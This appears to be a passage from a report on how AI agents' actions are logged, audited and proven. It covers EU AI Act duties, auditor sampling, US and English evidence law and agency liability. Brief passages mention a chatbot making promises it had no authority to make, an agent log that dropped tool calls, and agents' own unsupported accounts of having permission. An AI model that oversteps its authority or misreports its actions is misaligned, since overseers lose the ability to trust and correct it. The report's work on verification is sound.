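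Deployers must keep any logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Article 19, as quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places the same duty on providers. Both duties cover logs that the AI system generates automatically. Records of grants come from the authorization server and records of deliveries from the mail gateway, not from the AI system, so the duties may not cover the records that matter most for proving authority.

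The six-month minimum is also short for a dispute. An operator that kept logs only that long could delete the log of a 6 March email in early September. The Commission's AI Office can fine the operators it supervises for up to five years after an infringement, so a log could be deleted four and a half years before the power to fine expires.

### When the duties apply

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because the supporting standards and national authorities were late:

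| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment did not change the text of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. Many guides still give the old date of August 2026, including IAPP's article, which has it in its full title. *Digital Omnibus on AI* warns that most guidance still describes the old text.

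Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Selling one unit before the relevant date also exempts later units of the same type and model. A provider could therefore make a single sale in November 2027 and keep selling that design without the required logging. This would be harder to do with agents, because providers often replace the underlying AI model, which might count as a significant change.

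### Logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970 is one of two standards meant to fill in the details. It sets out common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log, as described in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and Zhao and colleagues record that it entered the final approval stage on 28 August. The listing for the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a planned publication date of 14 June 2027.

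The other standard, prEN 18229-1, is specific to the AI Act. European standards bodies began a formal consultation on it in May 2026, and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists publication for 30 May 2027, about six months before the first duties apply. If the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

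The draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system functioned in enough detail to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that meets this definition could show that a payment agent was making payments, as intended, without showing that anyone had permitted a particular payment. But the draft counts an expected change that fails to occur as an event, so a provider could log a missing approval. It defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", whereas a vendor that advertises "log integrity" may mean only that nobody has altered the entries. The draft also requires logs to be kept longer where harm would be irreversible.

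In the United States, NIST has come closer to addressing authority. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project to test existing identity standards on agents. One of its questions is how to link an agent's actions to a human's authorization so that nobody can later deny them, but it sets no requirements. A separate NIST draft from July 2026 covers the documentation of datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so, as Zhao and colleagues note, it has no field for describing an approval step.

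International experts agree on the general aims. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including traceable identity, auditability and human oversight, but report that some of the practices that support them are much more mature than others.

### How an auditor would test an agent's payments

ISAE 3000, the assurance standard behind the idea of an auditable claim, requires the criteria for judging a statement to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The claim "Our agent's payments are properly controlled" fails this test because two auditors could examine the same records and disagree about whether it is true.

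Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays suppliers. Under the company's policy, a finance manager who didn't request the purchase must approve every payment above €1,000 before it leaves the bank. The company wants an opinion on whether this control worked throughout 2026, when the agent made 600 such payments. An auditor might proceed as follows:

1. Read the policy and follow one payment from request to bank transfer. If the agent's own account can approve payments, the control is badly designed and there is little point in testing it further.
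2. Get the list of payments directly from the bank and compare it with the agent's log in both directions, to test completeness and occurrence.
3. Check the separation of duties. Nobody should be able to both approve a payment and change the supplier's account number, and the agent shouldn't be able to do either. The auditor searches the company's permission settings for accounts that combine these powers, including accounts that the same person controls.
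4. Select a random sample of payments, and add all the very large ones. For each, compare the approved amount and account number with the bank's record, and check that an eligible manager approved it first.
5. Try to make an unapproved payment of €1,500 in a test copy of the system, and confirm that the system refuses it.

The last test may need only a few attempts because the rule is fixed, provided the auditor also confirms that nobody changed the program or switched it off during the year.

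The size of the sample depends on how many failures the auditor is willing to risk missing. If 5% of payments lacked a proper approval, the chance that a random sample of 59 would contain none of them is about

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

An auditor who finds no failures in 59 payments can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. But 5% of 600 is 30, so more than two dozen of the 600 payments could still lack approval. If the auditor finds one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 8%, and the auditor needs to find out whether it was an isolated mistake or a fault that affects other payments.

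For this reason, auditors give opinions that a control worked "in all material respects". An operator that cites such an opinion as proof that a person approved every payment overstates it. But if the records are digital, a program can check all 600 approvals, and auditors can keep sampling for questions that need judgment, such as whether an invoice justified the payment.

A customer should also check what period a report covers. Many service companies provide a SOC 2 report, an American form of assurance report on controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period. A Type 1 report dated 31 December cannot show whether the agent had approval for a payment in May.

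The company could cheat by creating missing approvals after it learns which payments are in the sample. The auditor can prevent this by copying all the approvals before choosing the sample.

### Computer records in American courts

A party that offers a log as evidence in a US federal court may face two objections. One is that the log isn't genuine. The other is that it is hearsay, meaning a person's out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it states is true.

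Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence admits many business records even though they are hearsay. Someone with knowledge of the event must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time it happened. The business must also make and keep such records routinely. The opposing party can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a railway's accident report as a business record, because such reports were mainly useful for lawsuits. A court could exclude an operator's approval records for the same reason if the operator wrote them after a complaint.

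Many courts don't treat a machine's automatic output as hearsay, because under the rules of evidence only a person can make a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court applied this reasoning to a marker that Google Earth had placed automatically at a set of coordinates. The party offering such output still has to show that the machine produces accurate results. Since December 2017, Federal Rule of Evidence 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(14) allows the same for copies of electronic data, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes. Certification helps establish that a record is genuine, though what the record says may still be wrong. The opposing party receives notice and can challenge the certificate.

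The records of the press email would probably raise different questions:

| Record | Likely treatment | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's delivery entry | Machine output, which an expert can certify | Whether the agent or a person used the account |
| A grant that Alvarez approved | Often not hearsay, because giving permission is itself an act with legal effect | Whether Alvarez was the one who gave it |
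| A manager's later note that Alvarez approved the email | Hearsay, unless it meets the business-records rule | Whether the manager knew, and why they wrote it |
| The agent's explanation that it had permission | Unsettled | Whether any grant supports the explanation |

The agent's explanation is the weakest of these. Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that it is worth very little in a dispute, where people first ask for the mandate, which shows who authorized the transaction and within what limits.

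In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, with comments open until February 2026. The rule would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness and a human giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. The output would then have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments. A gateway's record of a delivery time would probably fall outside the rule, since reporting a time doesn't take expertise. An AI model's conclusion that someone else had taken over Alvarez's account could fall within it. The rule will take effect only if the Supreme Court adopts it and Congress doesn't block it.

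### The English presumption and the Post Office

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it wasn't. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission considered this impractical, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999, which left the presumption in its place.

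The Post Office scandal shows how dangerous the presumption can be. In 1999, the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran it. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, and told many that nobody else was having problems. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon data, around 700 of them in prosecutions by the Post Office. One of those convicted, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant, after her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more information about the system's faults.

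A group of subpostmasters sued, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose the problems. Parliament quashed hundreds more by legislation in May 2024.

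Agent logs can put an employee in the same position. Suppose a log attributes an approval to Alvarez, who denies giving it. If the court presumes that the system works, Alvarez needs evidence of a fault, most of which the operator holds. Faults can occur without tampering. Dai and colleagues found that SWE-agent dropped tool calls from its logs. Alvarez should ask for the list of known errors, complaints from other users, software changes during the period, and the names of everyone who could write to the log or act under another person's account. An operator that refuses to provide these while calling its system reliable is doing what the Post Office did.

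Reform of the presumption that computers work correctly has been slow, and it applies until Parliament or the courts replace it. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how criminal courts should treat records produced by software, and the consultation closed that April. It covered evidence generated by software, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs.

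### Authority and liability

An operator may have to pay for something its agent had no authority to do. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. Proof that nobody had authorized the chatbot's promise would not have helped the airline.

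The same result can arise in contracts through apparent authority, which depends on what the principal led the outsider to believe. Suppose a company tells suppliers that its purchasing agent handles all orders, but privately limits the agent to €1,000 per order. A supplier that accepts an order for €3,000 may be able to hold the company to it. The company's grant log would prove that the agent exceeded its limit, but the company would need evidence that the supplier knew about the limit. Including the limit with each order, as payment mandates do, would provide that evidence.

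These doctrines were developed for human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. A court might therefore skip the question of apparent authority and treat the order as the company's own.

A principal can also accept an unauthorized act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If the company learns about the €3,000 order and keeps the goods, it will probably have to pay for them. It should record the decision to keep them with its real date, because a backdated grant would make it look as if the agent had permission when it placed the order.

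Authority also doesn't protect an operator from liability. If Alvarez approves an email that reveals a client's secrets, the agent acts within its authority when it sends the email, but the client may still have a claim against the firm. Evidence of authority may then matter more for dividing the loss among the firm, the employee and the company that supplied the agent than for deciding the client's claim.

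In Australia, the Parliamentary Joint Select Committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. According to Neely, Recommendation 22 concerns agents that carry out tasks for which a person or company would otherwise be responsible, and calls for legal frameworks that can hold that person or company accountable. The recommendation doesn't change the law, and it addresses who should answer for an agent's actions rather than how to prove what the agent was allowed to do. Neely thinks a chat log is enough for low-stakes work such as drafting a summary, but that an operator needs proper records once its agent spends money, commits the business or advises customers.

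Courts can make a missing record count against the party that lost it. Under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable, but only if the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them and intended to deprive the other side of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive doesn't require intent. If a person claims compensation for harm from a defective product, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes that the product was defective if the defendant doesn't comply. The directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under rules like these, an operator without records can lose a case in which a verifier would have returned "undecidable".

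### Full records and privacy

These legal risks give operators a reason to record everything and keep it for years, but European data protection law limits both. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. The AI Act leaves these rules in force. An agent's log may contain whole emails and details about people who have never dealt with the operator. Approval records also reveal how employees work. The time Alvarez spends on each request can help an auditor detect careless approvals, but a manager could use it to rank staff.

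People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but the GDPR lets it keep what it needs for legal claims or to comply with a legal obligation. A client therefore can't use an erasure request to destroy the evidence in a lawsuit. The mere possibility of a lawsuit is a much weaker reason to keep every conversation.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on access and retention. For P-7, these would include the recipient, the attachment's hash, the grant and the times, but not the text of the email. Operators can reduce the remaining risk in several ways, each of which makes verification harder:

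| Remedy | Cost to the verifier |
|---|---|
| Store a hash instead of the content | The verifier needs the original from another source |
| Replace names with codes, and have a separate party keep the list of names | The verifier depends on that party to identify anyone |
| Encrypt each entry with its own key, and destroy the key later | The hash chain still verifies, but nobody can read the entry |
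| Keep the decision fields for years and the content for months | Nobody can later check rules that depend on the content's meaning |
| Show the full log only to an auditor who must keep it confidential | The customer has to trust the auditor's report |

Hashing protects short values poorly. There are ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that tries a billion hashes per second could recover any hashed number within ten seconds. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value to each number before hashing it. But the verifier then needs that value to check the entry, and the operator could block the check by claiming to have lost it.

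Short retention periods work only if the operator can suspend deletion when a dispute begins. The suspension has to cover every relevant system, including outside suppliers' systems, or the agent's log may survive while the grant it refers to is deleted. Suspending deletion doesn't help if the customer complains after the records are gone. An operator could exploit this by setting a retention period slightly shorter than customers usually take to complain and justifying it as a privacy measure. Customers can protect themselves by agreeing on a retention period for each log in the contract. They can also have an outside party keep the decision fields until the deadline for legal claims has passed, which is six years for most contract claims in England.
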